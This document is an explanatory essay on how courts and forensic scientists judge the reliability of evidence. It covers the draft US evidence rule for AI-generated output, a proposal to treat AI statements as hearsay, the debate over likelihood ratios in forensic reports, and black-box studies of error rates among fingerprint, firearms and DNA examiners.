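When the committee met on 7 May 2026, its reporter brought three new versions. One required an expert to establish that the output was reliable. Another also required an expert at trial, so that the other side could cross-examine one. Members preferred the third. It ordinarily requires the party offering the output to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but it allows a judge to accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The proposed committee note gives convincing validation tests and objective studies with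 a low error rate as examples of such proof.

The redraft replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", used a definition from a 2020 statute and dropped the exemption for simple instruments. It also required reasonable notice to the other side. It did not cover facts that a judge can accept without proof, such as a distance from Google Maps.

In the draft note, the committee says a judge should usually consider whether the training data represented the people in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in similar enough circumstances. The judge should also usually consider whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, whether the opposing party could get access to it, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. In the malpractice example, a high average score on medical examination questions would therefore not be enough. The patient's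 lawyers would need tests on comparable scans from comparable patients.

In the draft note, the committee also advises that when nobody can explain how a system works, the judge should in most cases find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. An expert can overcome this by explaining how developers trained the system and by producing validation studies that show few errors. The committee compared this with a human witness who relies on experience and has to show how it leads to a reliable conclusion. This standard is sensible for a neural network, because an account of its reasons may not reveal how it reached the answer, while a count of its errors on known cases is informative even if nobody understands the mechanism.

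The redraft gives less guidance on wording. Its fourth requirement, that the evidence reflect a reliable application of the method, is worded almost the same as the part of Rule 702 that now lets judges limit what human experts say. A judge could perhaps use it to exclude an unqualified "the doctor missed a tumour" from a system that is right about such scans four times in five. But a judge can tell a human witness to rephrase, whereas the AI's output has already been produced. The draft note suggests only that judges consider warning jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and should not be assumed reliable because a machine produced it.

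The committee agreed unanimously to discuss the redraft with technologists and practising lawyers in the autumn, and did not send it out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version was therefore more than three years from taking effect.

The autumn meeting was set for 15 October in Boston, according to PRIA's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*, a notice from a policy-tracking service. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the meeting was meant to decide first whether Rule 707 and a companion draft on deepfakes are necessary, and then how to write them. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. As of early December 2026, Rule 707 is still a draft.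 The parent committee, which next meets on 5 January 2027, would have to approve a new version before the public could comment on it.

### Treating AI statements as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes another way to close the gap in a forthcoming article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Bellin writes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would generally exclude it, because witnesses usually may not repeat what another person told them. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI. Some would still be admitted under the rule's many exceptions, and he considers this framework surprisingly well suited to sorting good AI evidence from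 bad.

The advisory committee thought the hearsay rule probably did not apply to AI, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin treats the same fact as a reason to exclude the statement unless an exception applies. His default is simple and familiar to judges, but the exceptions may not suit AI. Several of them depend on a person's situation, such as whether a speaker was too startled to make something up, and it is not obvious what the equivalent would be for a language model. The committee's questions about validation and training data bear more directly on whether the answer is likely to be right.

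### Outside the courtroom

These rules all control what a jury may hear, and they apply only once someone takes a statement to court. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether her doctor missed a tumour, and it answers yes. If she sues and offers that answer as evidence, a judge under the redrafted rule would want to know how the system performs on scans like hers, and the doctor's lawyers would have notice and time to find their own expert. If she instead relies on the answer to refuse treatment, no judge or equivalent checks it first, though the developer may have rules about how the system words such answers.

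A judge's method could not simply be applied to chatbots, because judges examine one piece of evidence at a time, over days or weeks, while hundreds of millions of people a week ask ChatGPT about health alone. Checks on that scale have to be done before the answers are given and cover a whole class of them, such as readings of scans or estimates of a legal claim's chances. The committee's questions about representative data, validation in similar circumstances and independent testing would work for such checks with little change. The exception for unusual cases would be harder to adapt, because a judge can look at a particular patient and decide that the validation studies do not cover her, whereas a chatbot would have to detect this itself during the conversation and state it in its answer.

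## The argument for likelihood ratios and the objections to it

Courts that stopped experts from overstating a finding often left them with phrases such as "consistent with", which don't indicate how strong the evidence is. Most specialists in forensic statistics want experts to give a likelihood ratio instead. Their argument, which Cuellar traces to a 1977 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley, starts from the fact that an expert and a jury know different things.

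### Why the expert should report only on the finding

A footwear examiner compares a mark on a windowsill with a shoe. The jury hears about that comparison and the rest of the case, which might include an alibi, a neighbour who saw somebody running and a stolen watch in the suspect's car. The comparison provides only the likelihood ratio, and the prior odds come from the rest of the case. Jurors don't know how soles wear down, so they need the examiner to tell them how probable the finding is under each hypothesis. The examiner should report only that and leave the prior and posterior odds to the jury, because judging an alibi is outside the examiner's expertise.

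The statistician I. J. Good proved that, given some reasonable assumptions, the strength of evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities rather than, say, their difference. The main assumption is that the strength of a finding depends only on its probability under each hypothesis. Suppose the examiner's report adds that a coin on the laboratory bench landed heads. The coin has nothing to do with the shoe, so it shouldn't change the strength of the evidence. But the mark and the heads together are half as probable as the mark alone, whichever shoe made it. The difference between the two probabilities halves, while their ratio stays the same. Any measure that ignores irrelevant facts like the coin must therefore depend on the ratio alone. Steven Lund and Hari Iyer accept this part of the argument in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022). They are statisticians at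 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the best-known critics of how experts use likelihood ratios.

The word "match" fails the test however jurors interpret it. If it means only that the features agree, it leaves out how common they are. Morrison (2017), in *A response to: "NIST experts urge caution in use of courtroom evidence presentation method"*, gives the example of a blond suspect and a blond offender, whose resemblance is much weaker evidence in Stockholm than in Beijing. If jurors instead take "match" to mean that the items share a source, it is a categorical conclusion, which only an infinite likelihood ratio could justify.

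The statement "It is 95% probable that the suspect's shoe made the mark" is flawed because, like any final probability, it depends on a prior. If the likelihood ratio is 1,000, the examiner can have reached 95% (odds of 19 to 1) only from prior odds of about 1 to 53. This amounts to assuming, before comparing the shoe with the mark, that about 53 other shoes were each as likely as the suspect's to have made it, and the jury never hears that assumption. If the examiner's prior also took account of a weak alibi, jurors who combine the alibi with the 95% count it twice.

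Some proposed scales of conclusions openly assume even prior odds. In *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory*, Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues (2016) accept the arithmetic but object that the expert then chooses a prior for the court.

### Where the numbers come from

Sometimes an examiner can calculate a likelihood ratio from data. Suppose a burglar breaks a window and police find fragments of glass on a suspect's clothes. A laboratory measures the refractive index (how strongly glass bends light) of the fragments and of the window. The numerator depends on how much the index varies within one pane, and the denominator depends on how common that index is among windows in general. One British survey measured 2,269 samples of window glass. A statistical model smooths these measurements into a curve, and the examiner reads the probabilities off the curve.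 *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (Lund and Iyer, 2017) works through a textbook case with ten measurements of glass from the window and five of glass from the suspect, and one version of the model gives a likelihood ratio of 196.

For many kinds of evidence, nobody has done such a survey. In its guideline, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2015) lets examiners use their own judgement instead, as long as they can explain the grounds for it. An examiner might judge that the suspect's shoe would leave marks like these 80% of the time and another shoe 2% of the time, which gives a ratio of 40. In many cases, ENFSI also wants examiners to estimate the probabilities of the possible results before they look at the evidence, at least to within a factor of ten, so that the result doesn't influence the estimates.

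These judgements can be poor. Morrison and colleagues cite an experiment in which handwriting examiners were off by an average of 20 percentage points when they estimated how often particular features occur. Such an error matters most when the examiner thinks a feature is rare. If 21% of writers form a letter in a certain way and the examiner guesses 1%, the likelihood ratio comes out as 100 instead of about 5.

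Supporters of the likelihood ratio disagree about whether an examiner's judgement is a good enough basis for one. ENFSI accepts ratios based on judgement as a structured way to reason from experience. Morrison, a forensic speech scientist, considers untested judgement indefensible. He wants laboratories to use measurements and models, and to test the whole system on samples of known origin. Without such tests, a ratio based on experience is open to the same criticism as the old testimony about thousands of hairs.

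### The rival hypothesis and the reference population

Changing either hypothesis can change the likelihood ratio. To put invented figures on the hair example, if half the people in a city are blond, finding that the suspect and the offender are both blond gives a ratio of 2. In a city where one person in 1,000 is blond, the same finding gives a ratio of 1,000. Morrison therefore wants the expert to tell the jury which population the figure refers to, so that jurors can decide whether that population was a sensible choice.

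The right population is often a mixture of groups. Suppose the suspect's shoe would certainly leave the features in the mark, and one in 1,000 shoes in the town would too. The suspect's housemates buy the same brand, and one in ten of their shoes would leave those features. The ratio then depends on how likely it is that a housemate left the mark if the suspect did not.

| Chance that it was a housemate's shoe, if not the suspect's | Probability of the finding if another shoe made the mark | Likelihood ratio |
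|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.2% | about 500 |
| 10% | 1.1% | about 90 |
| 50% | 5.1% | about 20 |

The percentages in the first column are prior probabilities, which the examiner was supposed to leave to the jury. Lund and Iyer point out that an examiner can avoid using them only when the finding is equally probable for every alternative source. The examiner's role is therefore harder to separate from the jury's than the argument for separating them suggests. The examiner could avoid the problem here by giving two ratios, 1,000 against a stranger's shoe and 10 against a housemate's.

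The rival hypothesis also has to be the one in dispute. ENFSI describes a man accused of sexual assault who has the complainant's DNA on his hands and says it got there through ordinary social contact. The finding could be millions of times more probable if the DNA is hers than if it is a stranger's, but nobody disputes that it is hers. The court needs to know how much more probable that quantity of DNA is after an assault than after social contact, and the answer may be "not much". ENFSI doesn't let examiners who lack data on this question switch to the easier one of whose DNA it is. They must at least state that the rarity of the DNA profile does not settle what happened.

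If a suspect says nothing, there may be no rival account to test. The examiner may then choose a reasonable one and warn that the ratio will change if the suspect offers a different account. But ENFSI cautions against choosing a rival to make the ratio as large as possible, and if nobody can formulate an alternative, the examiner has to tell the court that the strength of the finding is unknown. An AI system that calls a raised liver enzyme "several times more common in people with liver disease" also has to say who it is comparing them with, because a comparison with healthy people would give a different figure from a comparison with people who have just started a new medicine.

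### Putting the ratio into words

Morrison and colleagues give two verbal scales based on the European guideline. They use the same ranges of likelihood ratios but different wording.

| Likelihood ratio | "The observations are ... if H1 were true than if H2 were true" | "The observations provide ... for H1 relative to H2" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | slightly more probable | weak support |
| 10 to 100 | more probable | moderate support |
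| 100 to 1,000 | appreciably more probable | moderately strong support |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | much more probable | strong support |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | far more probable | very strong support |
| over 1,000,000 | exceedingly more probable | extremely strong support |

If the likelihood ratio is between 0.5 and 2, the examiner reports that the observations are about equally probable under either hypothesis, or that they support neither. If the ratio is below 0.5, the examiner inverts it and swaps the hypotheses.

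"More probable if" compares two probabilities of the finding, so it is a likelihood ratio in words. "Supports" mentions no probability, and Morrison and colleagues don't count it as an expression of a likelihood ratio. According to Marquis and colleagues, Ian Evett, who proposed the first forensic verbal scale, saw an advantage in "support". An examiner who writes that the results support one hypothesis rather than another does not state how probable that hypothesis is. The reader may still take "strong support" to mean that the hypothesis is probable. In the town with 10,000 other shoes, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 counts as "strong support" for a hypothesis that is only 9% probable. Some scales make this misreading easier by leaving out the rival hypothesis, so that the findings simply "support" the suspect's shoe.

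Words are also hard to combine. Two independent findings that each give "moderate support" might have ratios of 20 and 20, which multiply to 400 ("moderately strong"), or of 90 and 90, which multiply to 8,100 ("strong"). A reader who has only the words cannot tell which. At the top of the scale, a single phrase covers ratios from a million to a billion and beyond.

ENFSI therefore tells examiners to decide on a ratio before looking up the phrase, and to indicate the ratio's order of magnitude in the report. Marquis and colleagues also advise against using the phrase alone. They think verbal scales would be unnecessary if everyone were as comfortable with likelihood ratios as with kilograms, but that the words are useful for now, or "maybe simply reassuring". In 2025, SWGDAM recommended that DNA laboratories report the likelihood ratio whichever side it favours, unless the result is an exclusion.

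### From the 2009 standard to ISO 21043

The Association of Forensic Science Providers, whose members are laboratories in the UK and Ireland, published a standard for evaluative opinions in 2009. Freckelton, Gill and Nijboer (2012) say in *Forensic Statistics and Justice* that a likelihood ratio of 2,000 counts as "strong support" under that standard.

ENFSI built its 2015 guideline on this standard, with funding from the European Union. Under the guideline, examiners should weigh a finding under at least two hypotheses ("balance") and report the probability of the finding, never of a hypothesis ("logic"). Their opinion should be able to withstand cross-examination ("robustness"), and the report and case file should show how they reached it ("transparency"). The guideline covers every forensic discipline and allows no other way to assess the strength of a finding. According to the Netherlands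 Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), nearly sixty laboratories were meant to adopt it. The institute had used likelihood ratios in all its departments since 2010.

Morrison and colleagues list the interpretation part of the international standard ISO 21043, published in 2025, among the documents that advocate expressing likelihood ratios in words, either alongside numbers or in place of them. They also list the Royal Statistical Society, the American Statistical Association and the Forensic Science Regulator among the bodies that support the likelihood ratio. In the United States, practice has changed mainly for DNA. For fingerprints, the Justice Department's 2018 rules use the categorical conclusion "source identification" instead of likelihood ratios.

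### *R v T*

The best-known judicial attack on likelihood ratios came in October 2010, between the British and European standards, when the Court of Appeal of England and Wales overturned a murder conviction in *R v T*. Police had found a pair of Nike trainers in the defendant's house after his arrest, and the soles had the same pattern as marks at the murder scene.

*If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It (Part I)* (2012), a post on a blog about forensic science and the law, gives some of the expert's figures. The expert worked for the Forensic Science Service and compared four features of the shoes and the marks. About 20% of the shoes in the service's database had the same pattern, and 3% of the shoes sold with that pattern were size 11. If the expert were certain that a size 11 shoe had left the marks, these two figures would give a random-match probability of 0.6% and a likelihood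 ratio of about 167. The expert had to allow for uncertainty about the size, which lowers the ratio.

The expert kept the calculations out of his testimony. Freckelton and colleagues write that he did so for good reasons, to avoid any form of the prosecutor's fallacy. He told the jury that there was "a moderate degree of scientific evidence" that the trainers had made the marks.

The Court of Appeal held that the available footwear statistics were too unreliable for an expert to base an opinion on a mathematical formula, according to *R v T (2010)* (2010), a case note by the LCCSA, a solicitors' association. An examiner could still say more than that a shoe could or could not have made a mark, but the report then had to make clear that the view was subjective and based on experience. The summary *T, Regina v* adds that the court told examiners not to call such views "scientific", because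 jurors would take the word to imply precision and objectivity that the field did not have.

Part of this was reasonable. The jury had heard a phrase without the figures behind it, and the word "scientific" gave the opinion unearned authority, as it does in "reasonable scientific certainty". The figures were also open to challenge, because shoes that reach a forensic laboratory are not a random sample of the shoes people wear, and a national sales figure may not describe the shoes of people who could have been at the scene.

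The court's remedy made these problems harder to see. An examiner who relies on experience still has to judge how common the pattern is, but no longer has to show the estimate to anyone. The Open University, in a course that calls the decision "a judicial blunder", notes that people could spot the expert's mistake only because he had set out his reasoning.

Forensic scientists and statisticians replied quickly. Thirty-one people wrote or supported a position statement defending the likelihood ratio. *Evidence evaluation* (2011), a longer reply in the same journal, restated the principles and expressed concern that people would read the judgment as opposing the logical interpretation of evidence.

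Freckelton and colleagues think lawyers often confuse two proposals. The first is that jurors should use Bayes' rule to reach their verdict, which the Court of Appeal rejected in the 1990s as a distraction from the jury's proper task. The second is that an expert should report a likelihood ratio, which jurors can weigh however they like. A court can accept the second without accepting the first. But Freckelton and colleagues also agree with judges who worry about a "false air of authority", since a ratio depends on many assumptions, some of them weak.

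*R v T* restricted the use of likelihood ratios less than its critics feared. In 2013, the Court of Appeal read it as allowing an evaluative opinion without reliable statistics, provided the opinion has another sufficiently reliable basis. The Forensic Science Regulator now expects examiners who evaluate findings under competing hypotheses to express their conclusions, typically, as a likelihood ratio in numbers or words.

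### Whose likelihood ratio?

Lund and Iyer object that nothing in Bayesian theory justifies a juror using an expert's likelihood ratio, and better footwear data would not answer this objection. Bayes' rule describes how one person's beliefs should change. A juror's posterior odds are the juror's own prior odds multiplied by the juror's own likelihood ratio. If the juror uses the expert's ratio instead, the equation mixes two people's beliefs.

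They use a coin-tossing machine to show how much people's probabilities can differ. The machine produces five heads and then three tails, and three people estimate the probability of heads on the next toss. The first is sure that the machine is fair and answers 0.5. The second starts with no idea of its bias and calculates 0.6. The third suspects that each toss depends on the one before and calculates 0.325. All three have the same data and apply Bayes' rule correctly.

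An expert who calculates a ratio also makes choices of this kind. In the glass case, three ways of smoothing the same survey data give ratios of 196, 184 and 72. On the European scale, 196 and 184 are "moderately strong support" and 72 is "moderate support".

Lund and Iyer want experts to show how much such choices matter. The expert first states what makes a model reasonable, for example that it passes a standard test of fit to the survey data. The expert then calculates the ratio under many models that pass and reports the range, beginning with strict assumptions and repeating the process with looser ones. Lund and Iyer call the result an "uncertainty pyramid" because the range widens as the assumptions loosen.

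In their second example, software scored the similarity of 100,000 pairs of simulated fingerprints from different fingers, and no pair scored above 36. For a score of 37 or 38, the range of reasonable likelihood ratios had no upper limit. The data show that such scores are rare for prints from different fingers, but not how rare, so any particular large ratio comes from the model's assumptions.

Morrison called the objection a straw man, because a likelihood ratio need not express anyone's personal belief. It can come from measurements and a model, and jurors can rely on it if the system that produced it has performed well in tests on samples of known origin, under conditions like those of the case. A different number from another model is then no reason to exclude the evidence. Jurors who think the system performed only fairly well in the tests can use a lower figure.

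Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence: A closer look"*, concede the theoretical point that a juror "must assign their own LR". They agree that the expert's ratio cannot defensibly replace the juror's, but claim that nobody had ever suggested it should. In their account of a trial, the expert explains the ratio, the other side cross-examines, and the jurors accept, reject or adjust it. They say that checking how sensitive a ratio is to its assumptions is already normal practice, and that the choice of model often accounts for only a small part of the variation. They also point out that Lund and Iyer's argument would apply to any probability an expert gives, in whatever form. They were worried about the argument's effect in court because somebody had raised it in an Australian case 11 days after it appeared.

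The claim that nobody had suggested the handover is wrong. Lund and Iyer's 2022 paper quotes a 1992 article that advises experts to tell the court that "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". Bernard Robertson, who co-wrote that article, also signed the reply by Gittelson and colleagues. Two other statisticians openly defended the handover in 2018 and offered a proof that it works. Lund and Iyer showed that the proof holds only if one assumes roughly its conclusion. Cuellar's 2025 article still recommends that jurors use the expert's ratio directly, though it mentions the objection.

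Lund and Iyer are right that Bayes' rule does not oblige an expert to report a likelihood ratio, or a juror to adopt it. But their objection gives no reason to go back to "match" or "95% probable". An examiner who states a percentage makes all the same modelling choices and also adds a prior. The objection also does not weaken the case for weighing a finding under two stated hypotheses and leaving the rest of the evidence to the jury.

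The dispute matters more for some ratios than for others. Gittelson and colleagues argue that orders of magnitude matter most in evaluating evidence, and on that view the difference between 196 and 72 would seldom change a verdict. Lund and Iyer themselves expect little disagreement about a good DNA sample from one person. A ratio in the millions is much less secure when it depends on extrapolating to scores nobody has observed, and an expert who reports such a ratio without a range is overstating the evidence.

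In 2022 Lund and Iyer also described how a juror could treat an expert's ratio as a new piece of evidence, by asking how often this expert, or this method, reports such a figure when two items share a source and when they don't. A juror who has no idea how often this happens should hardly change their mind, even if the ratio is huge. Results from tests on samples of known origin would help the juror estimate these rates. Lund and Iyer think such tests show only that a model is reasonable, while Morrison thinks they justify using its output, but all three want the jury to see the results.

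## Tests of how often forensic conclusions are right

Careful wording does little good if the comparison behind it is wrong. In 2002, FBI researchers used DNA to recheck hairs that the bureau's examiners had matched under the microscope in real cases. According to PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), 11% of the matches paired hairs from different people. That figure depends partly on how often police had the right suspect, so it doesn't measure the examiners' skill alone. For most forensic methods, nobody had made even this limited measurement.

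### The reports of 2009 and 2016

In February 2009 the National Research Council of the US National Academies published a review of forensic science requested by Congress. It concluded that only DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect a sample to one person consistently and with high certainty. Giannelli's *Forensic Science* (2017) quotes its verdict that the courts had been "utterly ineffective" in dealing with the problem. According to NACDL, the council thought careful examiners could plausibly tell whether two fingerprints had a common source, but it rejected claims of a zero error rate.

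PCAST's 2016 report set out how to get the missing error rates. When a method depends on human judgement, nobody can check its individual steps because they happen in the examiner's head. PCAST therefore called for black-box studies, in which researchers give examiners samples of known origin and count the errors. It held that training, experience and professional certification could not replace these studies. It also said that if studies find a method has a false positive rate of 1 in 50, experts should not imply that theirs is lower.

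Fingerprint comparison and DNA analysis of samples from one or two people met this standard. PCAST found only one well-designed study of firearms examination and wanted at least one more. It found none that supported bite mark analysis, microscopic hair comparison, or matching a shoe mark to a particular shoe.

The Justice Department objected on the day of publication that PCAST had overlooked many suitable studies. PCAST asked for them, and three months later the department replied that it had none to add. Many existing firearms studies had a "closed-set" design, in which the correct gun is always among the options, so an examiner can find the answer by elimination. In its 2017 follow-up, PCAST wrote that such studies had underestimated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers by more than 100-fold.

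Some fingerprint specialists replied that doctors also rely on experience where they have no studies. PCAST answered that a doctor acts with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and that no rule of evidence requires a doctor's methods to be reliable.

### Fingerprint examiners

A false positive is an identification when the two prints come from different fingers, and a false negative is an exclusion when they come from the same finger. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) was the first large test of both errors. It ​included difficult pairs of different fingers, chosen by searching an FBI database of 58 million people for similar prints. The newest large test, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025), used the FBI's newer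 search system, which is better at finding similar prints.

| | 2011 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 169 | 156 |
| Pairs of prints in the pool | 744 | 300 |
| Pairs given to each examiner | about 100 | 100 |
| False positives | 0.1% (6 of 4,083) | 0.2% |
| False negatives | 7.5% (450 of 5,969) | 4.2% |

Unlike the 2011 percentages, the 2025 percentages include prints that examiners rejected as too poor to use. Without those prints, the 2025 false negative rate would be about 5%, and the false positive rate would still be about 0.2%. Hicklin and colleagues found no sign that the closer lookalikes led to more false identifications.

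One participant made most of the false identifications in the 2025 study. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) reports 11,394 responses to pairs from different fingers, so the average false identification rate of 0.2% means about 20 errors. That participant probably misidentified more than one in ten of the 80 or so such pairs they saw, while most of the others made no such error, so the average doesn't describe that participant or the rest.

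In the 2011 study, 85% of examiners wrongly excluded at least one print, although 65% had said they were unaware of having done so since their training. This is good evidence against relying on experience, because examiners in ordinary casework seldom learn that they were wrong. No two examiners made the same false identification in either study, so an independent second check would probably have caught all of these errors. It would have missed some false exclusions, since a second examiner repeated 15% of them in the 2025 study.

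The same data can produce different error rates. In the 2011 study, six errors in 4,083 is a false positive rate of 1 in 680, but PCAST told courts the rate could be as high as 1 in 306, as the Federalist Society's *White House Science Squad Blasts Forensics* notes. PCAST leaves out inconclusive answers and takes the highest rate reasonably compatible with so few errors. For a smaller test in Miami-Dade County, PCAST gave a rate of 1 in 18, while the researchers who ran the test had reported 3.0%. *Review of several false positive error rate estimates for latent fingerprint examination* (2018) also examines a rate of 1.1%, which it attributes to a committee of fingerprint specialists.

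The share of identifications that are right also depends on the prior odds. If ten of 1,000 pairs from a database search come from the same finger, examiners working at the 2011 rates would identify about six correctly and one or two wrongly, so about one identification in five would be wrong.

### Firearm examiners and the "inconclusive" dispute

A gun leaves marks on the bullet and on the cartridge case, the metal shell that held the powder. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the largest tests of firearms examiners. Researchers from the FBI and the Ames Laboratory sent bullets and cartridge cases to 173 volunteer examiners. About a third of the comparisons involved items from the same gun. The researchers estimated false positive rates of 0.7% for bullets and 0.9% for cartridge cases, and false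 negative rates of 2.9% for bullets and 1.9% for cartridge cases.

However, examiners answered "inconclusive" for about half of the comparisons between cartridge cases from different guns. Of 2,835 such comparisons, they made 26 identifications, 1,434 inconclusive decisions and 1,375 eliminations. Of 1,420 comparisons from the same gun, they made 1,056 identifications, 339 inconclusive decisions and 25 eliminations. The error rates depend on how one counts the inconclusive decisions.

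| Treatment of inconclusive answers | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 26 ÷ 2,835 = 0.9% | 25 ÷ 1,420 = 1.8% |
| Leave them out | 26 ÷ 1,401 = 1.9% | 25 ÷ 1,081 = 2.3% |
| Count them as errors | 1,460 ÷ 2,835 = 51% | 364 ÷ 1,420 = 26% |

Chumbley and colleagues used the method in the top row. The argument for it is that "inconclusive" is the right answer when a bullet is too damaged for anyone to reach a conclusion. But researchers who know which gun fired a bullet still don't know whether its marks were good enough to show it, so an examiner can answer "inconclusive" on every hard comparison without hurting their score. PCAST imagines a method that gives 990 inconclusive results, ten false positives and no correct answers in 1,000 tests. Its error rate is 1% by the top row's method and 100% by the middle row's, which PCAST prefers.

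The top row's method has a slightly awkward history. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2022) cites trial testimony that, until about 1998, a company that tests examiners counted inconclusive answers as errors. The company seems to have changed this partly because error rates in firearms comparison were high. *The Neglected Error* (2024) adds that when an examiner answers "inconclusive" instead of eliminating a gun, the false negative rate can look lower than it is.

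Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, recommend publishing the top and bottom rows together as limits, a practice they take from guidance on medical tests. The 51% is a worst case because it assumes that examiners forced to choose would have called all 1,434 pairs identifications, which nobody believes.

A likelihood ratio can show how strongly each answer supports one conclusion over the other, which a single error rate can't. In an earlier firearms test, examiners gave inconclusive answers for 1% of cartridge cases from the same gun and 34% of those from different guns. "Inconclusive" was about 33 times as probable if the guns were different, which makes it useful evidence for a defendant. In the test by Chumbley and colleagues, it was only about twice as probable. Laboratory policy may explain some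 of the difference, because some laboratories don't let examiners eliminate a gun on the basis of fine marks alone.

In the 2021 test, examiners reported an "identification" in 74% of comparisons between cartridge cases fired by the same gun and 0.9% of comparisons between cases fired by different guns. By the same calculation, an identification has a likelihood ratio of about 80, which is only "moderate support" on the European verbal scale. An identification based on unusually clear marks may be stronger evidence.

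### How an error rate caps evidential strength

Mistakes in the laboratory limit even the strongest DNA evidence. Suppose one person in a billion has the DNA profile from the crime scene. Suppose also that the laboratory wrongly reports a match for one in 1,000 pairs of samples from different people, perhaps because someone swapped two tubes. If the DNA is not the suspect's, a reported match must come from either coincidence or error:

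P(reported match | different people) ≈ 1/1,000,000,000 + 1/1,000 ≈ 1/1,000

If the laboratory nearly always reports true matches, the numerator of the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the ratio for the report is about 1,000. It would still be about 1,000 if only one person in a trillion shared the profile. To raise this limit, the laboratory has to make fewer errors, or someone has to repeat the test. A second laboratory with the same error rate could raise it to about a million if the two laboratories' errors were independent. A second test would not help if a police officer had mislabelled the sample before either laboratory received it.

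The 1 in 1,000 figure is an illustration, but PCAST thinks human and technical failures in DNA testing may well be hundreds of times more common than coincidental matches. A laboratory could fairly argue that its average error rate overstates the risk in a case where its checks found no contamination, but it would need evidence of how much those checks reduce the risk.

### Testing software that calculates likelihood ratios

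To test a program that produces likelihood ratios, testers run it on many pairs of known origin and check whether it gives high ratios to items from the same source. They can't simply count wrong answers, because nobody knows the true ratio for a sample. Vergeer (2026), in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, ran such a test with measurements of 1,053 glass panels from casework at the Netherlands Forensic Institute. Vergeer used a third of the panels to fit the model, a third to choose between versions of it, and the last third for the final test, so that the program could not do well just by fitting the panels used to develop it.

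The usual score is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for same-source pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) for different-source pairs]

A perfect program scores 0, and a program that always gives a ratio of 1, which provides no information, scores 1. If the program gives a ratio of 1,000 to a same-source pair, the term for that pair is only about 0.001. If it gives the same ratio to a different-source pair, the term is about 10, so confident mistakes make the score much worse.

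The score also reflects calibration, which for likelihood ratios means that a ratio of 1,000 occurs 1,000 times as often among same-source pairs as among different-source pairs. Testers can correct a badly calibrated program by adjusting its output to fit known samples. Without this step, Vergeer's model greatly improved on earlier ones of its type, but a system with corrected output still scored 1.5 times better. But a corrected ratio is harder to explain, because it is no longer simply the similarity of two items divided by how common their features are.

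Very large likelihood ratios are hard to check. When two samples come from different sources, a calibrated program reports a ratio of a million or more at most once in a million comparisons, so testers would need many millions of these comparisons to confirm that rate.

Many DNA samples are mixtures from several people, which examiners interpret with software. In 2016, PCAST accepted some programs for mixtures of three people, provided that the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. William Thompson's *Uncertainty in Probabilistic Genotyping of Low Template DNA* (2023) describes a federal criminal case in which two widely used programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, analysed the same small sample. Both results supported the hypothesis that the person in question had not contributed to it, but STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 and TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million,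 depending on the reference population. On the European scale, the STRmix result is "moderate" support and the TrueAllele result is "extremely strong".

Thompson compared the programs' results at each location on the DNA. The programs used different thresholds for separating signal from noise, estimated each contributor's share differently and used slightly different modelling assumptions. TrueAllele also used an ad hoc procedure to assign ratios at some locations. Small differences compound because each program multiplies the ratios from all the locations, so a factor of two at each of 20 locations becomes a factor of about a million. A good average score doesn't show which program was closer to the truth for this sample. Thompson proposed testing programs on known samples that closely resemble the one in the case.

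### Should jurors see the test results?

Lund and Iyer (2024) use a numerical example in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* to argue that jurors need to see test results. They imagine a juror, Alice, who hears a fingerprint examiner, Bert, report an identification. Alice assumes that Bert has some skill but doesn't know how much. Averaging over the possibilities, she thinks he would say "identification" with probability 8/15 if the prints share a source and 2/15 if they don't, a likelihood ratio of 4. Bert then shows her the results of the 2011 fingerprint study as his test record, and her ratio rises to 358. If he had instead claimed a likelihood ratio of a billion and shown no test results, hers would have been about 2.

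These numbers depend on what Alice believed at the start. Lund and Iyer don't think calling a method "validated" is enough, because testing has no point at which a method suddenly becomes trustworthy. They want experts to publish a table with a row for each test and its conditions, so that lawyers can point to the tests most like the case.

In practice, someone like Bert would rarely have thousands of test results of his own. The 2011 figures come from 169 people, and he might resemble the one participant in the 2025 study who made most of the false identifications.

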